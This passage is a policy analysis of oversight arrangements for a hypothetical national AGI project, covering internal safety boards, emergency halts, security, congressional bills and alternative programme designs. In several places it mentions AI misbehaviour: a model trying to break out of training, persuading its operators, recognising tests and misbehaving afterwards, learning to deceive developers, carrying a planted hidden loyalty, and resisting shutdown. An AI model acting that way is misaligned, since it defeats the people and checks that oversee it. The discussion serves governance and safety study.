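Forethought suggests limiting a public project to the first and most expensive stage of training and to testing models for safety. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would preserve some of the competition that a merger usually destroys, while keeping the largest training runs in one place. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in the media.

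Competition restrains a company even when its managers dislike it, but the limits on a public project last only as long as officials keep them. Forethought wrote that it had not seen a convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules. Inspectors and independent boards might help if they could act before the project became too powerful to restrain.

### Where the remedies conflict

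Sharing AI widely makes it harder for a small group to have the only powerful system, but it also gives thieves more places to steal from. To limit any one project's lead, Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If chips and algorithms each contribute a fourfold gain a year, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress.

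In late 2026, the theft of a model ten months behind the best might not matter much, because anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind the leading models. The theft would matter more if a national project pulled so far ahead that a model ten months behind its best was still more capable than anything China had. People outside the project would also most need access then, because its leaders would have the greatest advantage over them.

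Selling access over the internet keeps the weights in one place, but customers can still misuse the model. The government restricted Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way past its safeguards, though Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Rules that give the public powerful AI and rules that let officials withdraw it quickly can both be sensible, but a president could use the power to withdraw access to cut off opponents. Giving courts, legislators and outside inspectors supervised access would carry less risk of misuse than selling a model to everyone, and would still prevent the executive from having a monopoly.

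Security rules can help or hinder a coup. If very few people have access to the model's weights, outsiders will struggle to steal them and junior employees will struggle to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. But those few people can use the model with hardly anyone watching. Inspectors looking for a hidden loyalty need to see the model, its training data and its code, so the project has to trust more people with material that a spy would want.

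If a government buys military AI from several suppliers and one has planted a hidden loyalty, the others' systems may still work as they should. But this has a similar drawback, because the government can easily replace a supplier that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Refusals would have little effect unless most suppliers had the same limits, which a law could ensure more reliably than separate contracts.

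If there are several projects, they will also continue to race one another. Forethought suggests that companies could need a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model, which would let them stay separate without rushing to beat one another. But a president who controlled that body could approve a friendly company's plans and block everyone else's, and would soon have something close to a single project.

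## What safeguards have been proposed inside a government programme?

A body that approves AI training needs rules about who sits on it and what happens when its members refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules, along with six other safeguards, for a hypothetical US government project that has taken over AGI development. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable.

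### The seven safeguards

Technical staff would probably notice a dangerous ability before anyone else, so Hastings-Woodhouse starts with rules that make them report it. They would report at fixed times, perhaps every quarter, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Under company policies in 2025, OpenAI tested again at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, those intervals are about three, six and eight months. Reports would go to the project's leaders and to its audit and risk teams. Staff would have to report abilities well short of those that require a pause, so that leaders had time to prepare.

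The project would set thresholds for pausing a model's use as well as its development. Hastings-Woodhouse wants tests that measure the dangerous ability itself, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. Many tests in 2025 covered much easier tasks. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, but a government racing China could still lower its safeguards for the same reason.

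Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board by law to decide whether a model is technically safe to train or use, with the power to refuse permission. Its members would be civilians who understood how AI could cause a catastrophe, and they would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site. They would be appointed in a similar way to members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons safety board, which each have five seats that the president fills with the Senate's consent. Unlike the weapons safety board, this one could give orders, including an order to stop a training run. It would leave strategy towards other countries to the rest of the government, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that strategy is hard to separate from safety, since fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the members accept. Qualified candidates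 might also be scarce, because the project would have hired many of them.

Two teams inside the project would do the more detailed checking. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster before every major decision. Its members would have no say in whether to go ahead, so they would have less reason to adjust their estimates to suit a decision. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also distinguished estimating the risks of hazardous chemicals from deciding what to do about them. It did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate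 teams that meet often.

A geopolitics division would track AI progress abroad, mainly in China. It would be separate from the developers, because people who want to go faster may exaggerate how close a rival is. It would also write detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Under the plan for a pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, share evidence of the danger if possible, and start work on a treaty.

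Neither country would trust such a treaty unless it could check for secret training, so another group would try to develop a way to do this. The group could work at a national laboratory such as Sandia, outside the most secret part of the project, so that foreign researchers could take part. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but a chip that has run a forbidden calculation looks the same as one that hasn't. The group would therefore study chips that monitor their own calculations or block some of them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated work, and a RAND report's estimate that such chips could take several years to develop and deploy.

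The remaining safeguard limits how much AI may speed up the project's own research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The board would approve a plan that capped the speed-up, limited AI's authority, and listed safety problems for AI researchers to work on. The cap could matter early in a project, since AI was probably already speeding up development at Anthropic in 2026.

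### One model's path through the project

If the project wanted to train a model with four times the effective compute of its last one, the technical team would present a safety case to the board, and the risk team would supply its own estimate of the danger. The board could approve the run only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the share of votes required or the size of the board. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so any two could block the run.

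This vote takes place before pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Nobody can test the model because it doesn't exist yet, so the team has to base its case on the behaviour of smaller models, forecasts and the security of the site.

When pre-training ends, the team has a model to test and returns to the board with a new case. The team needs another supermajority vote before it can begin post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and do particular kinds of work well.

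The board votes again before anyone in the project uses the finished model. It can approve some uses and not others. For example, it might let safety researchers use the model to look for faults in older systems but forbid using it to help design its successor. The safety case for this vote must also cover what staff would do if a serious danger appeared after they started using the model.

After that, the board must vote to approve any further access for the model, such as to the internet, sensitive data or more computing power. If the board refuses, the model's access stays the same, and the team can do more research and ask again. The board can refuse without proving that the model is dangerous.

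These checkpoints leave a gap during post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had to pause in July 2026. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, the board would not vote again until post-training was over, so the project would have to rely on reporting rules and emergency halts until then.

### When a junior engineer asks for a halt

Under one proposal, a junior engineer who notices that a model seems to be trying to break out of its training environment can stop the run at any hour without a manager's permission. The engineer calls a designated senior colleague, who carries out the request. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever is on duty has no contact with the model, so it can't persuade them to let the run continue.

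By about 3 a.m., the engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, they pass it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours. The board can then extend the pause or allow training to resume. Before it resumes, the technical team must present a new safety case and win another supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse gives these times only as examples.

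Once a halt reaches the board, a minority of members can keep the run stopped. The halt is less secure in the first few hours, when managers may settle the matter themselves. A manager who is behind schedule could make a quick repair and call the problem solved. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against such repairs because they can teach a model to deceive its developers instead of behaving better.

A saboteur could also misuse the power to stop a run. The project could instead let staff only request a halt, which the audit or risk team would quickly review. That might be too slow if an AI could improve itself drastically within hours, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but hard to rule out. False alarms would cost fairly little if the project dealt with them quickly. A computing cluster that cost $100 billion and lasted four years would lose about $3 million of its value in an idle hour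 and about $6 billion in three idle months. It therefore makes sense to let anyone stop a run briefly but require senior approval for a long pause.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis with China. The data centres would have no outside connection, so nobody could switch them off remotely, and the order would go through the same designated colleague.

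### Whether the borrowed procedures work

Hastings-Woodhouse bases the emergency reports on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency delivered it to everyone at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. A declassified history cited by Hastings-Woodhouse reports that critical intelligence had taken nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and that CRITIC cut this to under an hour in its first year. The State Department runs drills that aim for less than ten minutes.

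These figures show that officials got the messages quickly, but not that they understood them or made better decisions. A president could find it harder to interpret odd behaviour by an AI model than a report of missile launches.

For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something like the NRC's differing professional opinions process. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study of six federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, describes the process. An employee or contractor who thinks an NRC decision is wrong submits a written objection. At least three people review it, preferably experts from outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can suggest candidates for one of the places. The reviewers report to a senior official, who decides. Objectors can stay anonymous by having someone else represent them, and employees can appeal.

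The best evidence for the process comes from the agency itself. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 past objectors who still worked there. All nine who replied said that managers had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded objectors who had left the agency, some of whom may have had worse experiences. Among all NRC staff, 15 per cent were unwilling to use the process and 18 per cent feared that using it could harm their careers. Another 46 per cent were unsure whether it would.

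POGO also reports a survey in which every objector who replied had suffered at least some negative consequences, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out that these 2016 figures might come from a single person. It finds stronger evidence of fear in a 2015 survey, in which only 68 per cent of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

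The process is also too slow for an AI project. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, according to POGO. Under rules issued by the NRC (2023), officials aim to decide within 135 working days and settle any appeal within another 77, or about ten months in all. If effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, an AI project could be training a model with nearly ten times as much effective compute by the time an appeal was settled. The 2023 rules also introduced a rapid route, and the agency revised the programme again in March 2026 to save time, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). But POGO warned that speeding up reviews could make them worse.

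Giving workers the power to stop work has a longer history in industry. Workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and many construction and manufacturing companies give their staff stop-work authority, the right to halt a task they think is unsafe. Airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. In December 1978, for example, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew the fuel was low but didn't make the danger clear enough, and ten people died.

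Hastings-Woodhouse calls stop-work authority common and effective, and cites evidence that accidents often happen because junior staff fail to get a warning across. That evidence is a good reason to encourage people to speak up, but it doesn't show how many accidents stop-work rules prevent.

The legal precedent is narrower than the proposal. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Two men had refused to walk on a mesh screen shortly after a colleague fell through it and died. The ruling protected them from punishment but did not give them the right to stop the factory.

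### Gladstone AI's plan for security and oversight

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses on how to keep rivals from stealing the model or wrecking the data centre, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse mentions only briefly. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers and data centre builders.

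Former special forces soldiers who toured a large AI data centre in November 2024 identified an attack costing about $20,000 that could put a $2 billion site out of action for at least six months. Defending against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would be much harder to remove. China makes many of the electrical parts that data centres need, and a single Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers. Anyone who took over one of those chips would have privileged access to its server.

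The brothers concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. One former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws, which together would have let someone copy some of the company's most valuable secrets, had gone unrepaired for months. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. The brothers also told Perrigo that attackers had attacked a US company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property.

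Readers can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and many details in the published report are blacked out. The claim about every laboratory depends heavily on the judgement of former officials. But *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a separate research institute, also concludes that the data centres being built are not on track to resist the most capable states, and that protection is easier and cheaper to include at the start than to add later.

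Harris and Harris want new data centres far from cities, with intelligence agencies involved in the design from the beginning. They argue that protecting a model from theft also requires protecting the building from attack. If a rival destroyed the secure site, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one, where the model would be easier to steal. The project would vet staff thoroughly, monitor their communications and have a way to clear foreign researchers. The brothers say that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people of Chinese descent, including some US citizens, through their relatives in China. They would vet for such ties even though this could exclude many loyal researchers.

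They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI efforts from its first day, because they doubt defence alone would be enough. They accept that this could lead to escalation but expect China to attack American AI development anyway. Their approach could still start the cycle of sabotage that critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction fear, and sooner than China would have.

Their oversight plan is less complete. They suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project while companies do the daily work in partnership with the government. Several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control of the AI, would have to agree before any training run that might produce a dangerous weapon or a model that escapes control. A full-time specialist would assess the risk of losing control, report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over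 development. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

Harris and Harris take seriously the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The 12 current or former laboratory researchers they asked, a small and non-random sample, typically put that risk at between 10 and 80 per cent. Harris and Harris are optimistic that a project could solve the problem well enough, but they want it to be able to stop if the evidence is unfavourable.

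| | Hastings-Woodhouse | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Keeping the option to stop | A substantial lead over China |
| Who approves a risky training run | A board created by Congress, by supermajority | Several leaders with different responsibilities |
| Who assesses the danger | A risk team, with separate auditors | A control specialist who reports to the leaders |
| What to do if control looks too hard | Pause, tell China and seek a treaty | Halt or build narrower systems, while delaying China |

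A board outside the project's management is a stronger check than an internal specialist, whom leaders can ignore if they want to go ahead. The brothers want overseers to talk to researchers directly and constantly, which is a good way to keep such a board informed. Dozens of people in government and AI companies told them that company policy teams filtered what officials learned. A board that relied on formal safety cases might also hear only what managers had approved.

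The brothers' choice of the Department of Energy is more doubtful. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* reports that the department had punished contractors for retaliating against whistleblowers only three times in 20 years, and that one of those punishments was a stern letter. The partnership the brothers propose would give contractors much of the AI work.

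### If nobody can write the safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse compares AI safety cases with those for nuclear reactors. The NRC expects designers to show that a reactor core would suffer a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but an AI model has no comparable parts.

Testing a model many times is a poor substitute. A tester who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaved in fewer than one task in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, because

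0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A project could easily run 30,000 tests. The calculation holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones and the model behaves the same way on both. A model that recognised the tests could pass all of them and still misbehave in real use.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, but argues that the project should keep its standard anyway, which means it will probably have to pause. The project should also pause if it becomes clear that nobody can develop reliable tests in time. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that these rules would delay AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs.

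This answer is consistent, but a government that founded a project to win a race might not accept it. The board would decide how much risk was acceptable, so its members could keep the project moving by accepting more risk. They might approve a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe because they feared that China would take a 10 per cent chance, and the proposal's rules would allow it.

As a partial safeguard, Harris and Harris suggest that a project unable to control a broad superintelligence could instead build narrower systems that still gave the United States an advantage. This would be safer if a narrow system were enough for the government's purpose, but officials might keep broadening it as China caught up.

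### If the president wants to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the president the power to stop a training run but does not discuss what would happen if a president ordered one to continue after the board had refused to allow it. An act of Congress would make the board's decision binding, but the project's staff would still work for the president.

A president could also change the board. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, before his term ended. Hanson called this "contrary to existing law", according to Utility Dive, while the White House said the president could remove people within his own executive branch. The month before, the Supreme Court had given presidents broad freedom to dismiss most members of independent agencies without cause. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, later told lawmakers that "on any given day, I could be fired by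 the administration" (E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*).

A president can weaken a regulator without dismissing anyone else. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that the NRC is rewriting its regulations under White House leadership, and that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, joined a steering board inside the NRC. An AI board modelled on the NRC could lose its independence in the same way.

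Requiring a supermajority of the board would help somewhat. If a project needed four votes out of five, a president would have to replace more opponents than under a simple majority, and the Senate would have to confirm their successors. Leaving seats empty would not help the president, because a board with too few members to vote could not approve anything and the project would have to stop. A president in a hurry would then have to persuade the Senate, get the law changed or openly break it.

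Harris and Harris use the chain of command for nuclear weapons as a model and ask what codes and keys an AI project should have, but they leave the question open. If several board members each held part of a code needed to start a large training run, a president couldn't start one just by giving an order. But the project's engineers would control the computers and could probably bypass the code, so the arrangement would give Congress or a court time to act but might do little else.

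### Whether staff could object in secret

A secret project would need to hear objections from its staff while preventing staff from telling almost anyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse would let staff object anonymously through a representative, and would have Congress strengthen whistleblower law. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about its likelihood. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also uncertain whether the law protects people who use an internal dissent channel, since the federal office that handles whistleblower cases told POGO that nobody had tested this in court.

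Anonymity would be hard to maintain. If only eight people had seen a test result, their managers could probably guess which of them had objected to it. The NRC's process has less of this problem because it deals mostly with decisions that many engineers know about.

The State Department's dissent channel shows how senior officials can react when an objection embarrasses them. POGO found that employees used it only about five to ten times a year, and that officials had sometimes punished those who did. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army. She received a formal reprimand but kept her post. When more than 1,000 employees signed a dissent against Trump's first travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they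 should "get with the program or they can go".

Harris and Harris want whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and trusted channels between researchers and government officials. But they also want the project to monitor its staff's communications and limit information about major decisions to a small group. They acknowledge that oversight and security conflict, but do not settle how to balance them.

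Security officers could use that monitoring against people who objected. They could also suspend an objector's clearance, which would end their work on a classified project. American courts rarely question such decisions. In 2011 the State Department suspended the clearance of Peter Van Buren, a diplomat who had published a book criticising its work in Iraq. The department said the book contained classified information, while Van Buren said the department was retaliating against him. An AI project could make such retaliation harder by requiring its inspector general to review any action against the clearance of someone who had recently raised a safety concern.

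## How could a state programme be checked, redirected or replaced from outside?

An internal board can restrain a programme only while the programme's leaders tolerate it. Outsiders have proposed remedies that rely less on the leaders' goodwill: putting the programme under ordinary law, giving it a safer purpose, banning the work, or sharing it with other countries. Most of them had private companies in mind, so it is often unclear whether their proposals would bind a state.

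### What Congress can find out

Congress controls the money for any American programme, but members can use that power only if they know what they are paying for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the plant being built at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. In February 1944 Stimson told three House leaders about the atomic bomb, and they agreed to get its funding passed without telling other members what it was for.

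The rules are stricter now. The Pentagon must usually notify the congressional defence committees at least 30 days before it starts a special access programme, the most tightly guarded kind of classified project. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary may tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. They can't discuss a safety case with an outside expert, so they are unlikely to find a mistake in it.

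A legislature can restrict a programme by cutting its funding, but some of the work may continue. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But a classified annex allowed some of its tools to be used in foreign intelligence work, and the *National Journal* reported in 2006 that the National Security Agency had taken over parts of the project.

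Congress has begun to ask about AGI specifically. In the defence act for 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to forecast how advanced AI will develop and plan how the department would adopt and govern it. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report could give Congress early notice of a national project, but the committee is made up of the department's own officials and cannot stop one.

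An amendment put before the U.S. Congress in June 2026 would have the Pentagon review classified papers on AGI and companies' safety frameworks, and define tiers of AGI to guide intelligence gathering and purchasing. Officials could use those tiers as thresholds for a pause or as a list of systems to buy.

Secrecy can weaken even a rule aimed at the government. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 would keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions and restrict its use in domestic surveillance. The Pentagon would have to send Congress unclassified notices, but it could put important details in classified annexes, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

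### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Anyone who developed a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the code, training data and weights on request. The testers would look for signs of loss of control, deception of the developers, and ways a foreign enemy could use the model as a weapon.

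Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part in the tests could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would have no power to block a participating developer's release, whatever the tests found. The results would go into a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days.

The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. Although the clause requires only options, a law intended to check private companies could produce the first official plan for taking them over.

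The bill would barely apply to the programme that followed such a takeover. It covers a "person" who develops AI for interstate or foreign commerce, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on that presumption when it ruled that the Postal Service could not use a procedure for challenging patents that was open to any "person". A contractor would count as a person, but it could argue that a model built only for the military was not for commerce. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer, so a state laboratory could use its best model internally for years without that counting as deployment.

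Fining a federal laboratory would achieve little if the money stayed within the federal government, but Congress could let states collect the fines. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant. By October, Congress had passed a law that let states fine federal sites over hazardous waste.

The choice of tester is a more serious weakness. The Department of Energy runs Genesis and would be an obvious agency to host a national AGI project, so it could end up testing its own model. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest before Congress broke it up.

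MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a first step but proposes two additions. Developers would have to disclose information before training a model or using it internally, and the permanent plan would cover superintelligence projects in other countries.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse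 and have to be reintroduced.

### The December bills

By early December there were three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

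The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, developers could be training models with 64 times as much by then.

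A commerce secretary could block a company's model but would struggle to block one that the president had ordered, because the president can dismiss the secretary. A military system might also fall outside the original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte framed around AI in interstate and foreign commerce.

Legislators have written a broader definition in S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress that covers any AI developed, bought or used by the Defense Department or on its behalf. A frontier safety law could use similar wording to cover every federal agency and give enforcement to a body whose members the president cannot easily remove.

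Clear laws could also make an improvised takeover of private companies less likely. The Institute for Law & AI objects to officials using legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI against a company without due process. It wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

### Whether Amodei's waiting period would bind a state

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's framework would let the government block or delay models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would apply to companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026).

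He went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that frontier laboratories be required to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

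Anthropic's June framework sets rules for companies, so it would not automatically bind a ministry, even though a national project would easily meet its $1 billion spending test. Contractors in a joint venture might have to follow the rules while the government employees working beside them would not. Congress could close this gap by applying the same duties to whoever trains the model, public or private.

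The wait would suit a state programme because it would come just when AI might begin to speed up AI research. It may be too short for an outside review as slow as METR's, but evaluators already working inside the programme would probably be quicker. A 90-day wait would also use up the American lead over China in released models, so the president would have a strong reason to ask for a waiver.

### Oversight of Genesis

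The Genesis Mission is the only state effort that outsiders can try to oversee now. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Institute for Law & AI) that a president cannot create new funding or legal authority by executive order. Congress had already given the Department of Energy $150 million, available until September 2026, for "transformational" AI models, including "self-improving" ones that could help design chips and energy technologies. Congress can therefore attach conditions whenever the department asks for more money.

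The proposal focuses on dual-use research, which can help people or harm them. An AI system connected to large biological datasets and a robotic laboratory could speed up drug development but also make a dangerous pathogen easier to modify. When Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in December 2025, the White House had withdrawn the 2024 oversight policy for such research and not finished a replacement. They want officials to update the oversight rules as the platform grows and to decide who may use the platform. Otherwise, a private scientist who combined a federal model with experiments in an independent laboratory might fall outside federal oversight.

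The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, announced in July 2026 that it would lead 10 Genesis projects and take part in 19 others. About 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons work. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory, wants the department to disclose each project's funding, location, contractors and links to classified programmes before that project proceeds.

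It also wants written standards for when staff may rely on AI, independent validation of the results, and a named person or body accountable for mistakes. If an AI summarises a safety requirement wrongly, a worker could enter a room with the wrong protective equipment. Livermore and the department accept that AI needs human oversight, but Tri-Valley CAREs argues that having a scientist glance over a model's output is not enough.

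These requests have no legal force, and independent reviewers would need clearances to see much of the work. The requests also deal mainly with laboratory accidents and misuse, so they would not be enough if a president redirected the platform towards AGI.

### Giving the programme a safer purpose

Some people accept a large state programme but want it to do something other than win a race. Samuel Hammond made an early case for this in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He proposed compelling the leading companies to share their plans confidentially and work together on alignment, under civilian officials.

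Hammond sorts AI work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. For somewhat stronger models, they would disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the weights private. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres cut off from outside networks. Few academic researchers can afford the computers needed to examine the insides of large models, so some state sites would also let them do that work there.

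Hammond's project would still speed up capabilities, as he intends. He wants the government to train models larger than companies can justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers can study them years before such models reach the market. If alignment proved impossible, he argues, the project would at least produce evidence for shutting everything down. But the experiment could itself cause a disaster if a model were stolen or manipulated its operators, and officials who owned the world's most capable model might find a reason to use it.

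Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to train models far beyond the private frontier, and put the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 money. Companies' spending on AI has since far outgrown both figures. A government could still use a modest budget to pay for risky experiments that no company would want to attempt.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model because Apollo was civilian and largely public. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that secret, military AGI would destroy public trust and push China into a race to build giant projects, which China excels at. The programme they propose would pay for AI in schools and hospitals, safety research,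 and careful diplomacy with China.

The plan would also pay for new routes to AGI, a national store of training data and a rapid expansion of electricity supply. All three would probably bring AGI closer, and nothing in the plan would make the programme stop if safety research fell behind. Openness would let outsiders find faults sooner, which is an advantage over Hammond's sealed sites. But the word "peaceful" may not reassure Chinese leaders, because the stated aim is to keep the United States ahead and the first Apollo programme was itself part of a race.

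Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would use an Apollo-style programme to build controllable systems instead of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would put public effort into tools such as protein-folding models, which are highly capable at one task but don't act autonomously. He would also cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which models run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

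None of the three programmes exists, and his is the only one designed to hold back general capabilities, although better tools for designing chips would still help AGI developers indirectly. His plan depends on the caps, because without them companies would carry on towards AGI while the state built something else. The caps would force some companies to stop at once, since the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

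### A national ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands.

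*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence. It would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to deceive people.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it had harmed nobody. The sponsors said that existing models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their description the bill would outlaw models already in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The ban also covers possession, so safety researchers would need an exemption to keep a forbidden system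 for study.

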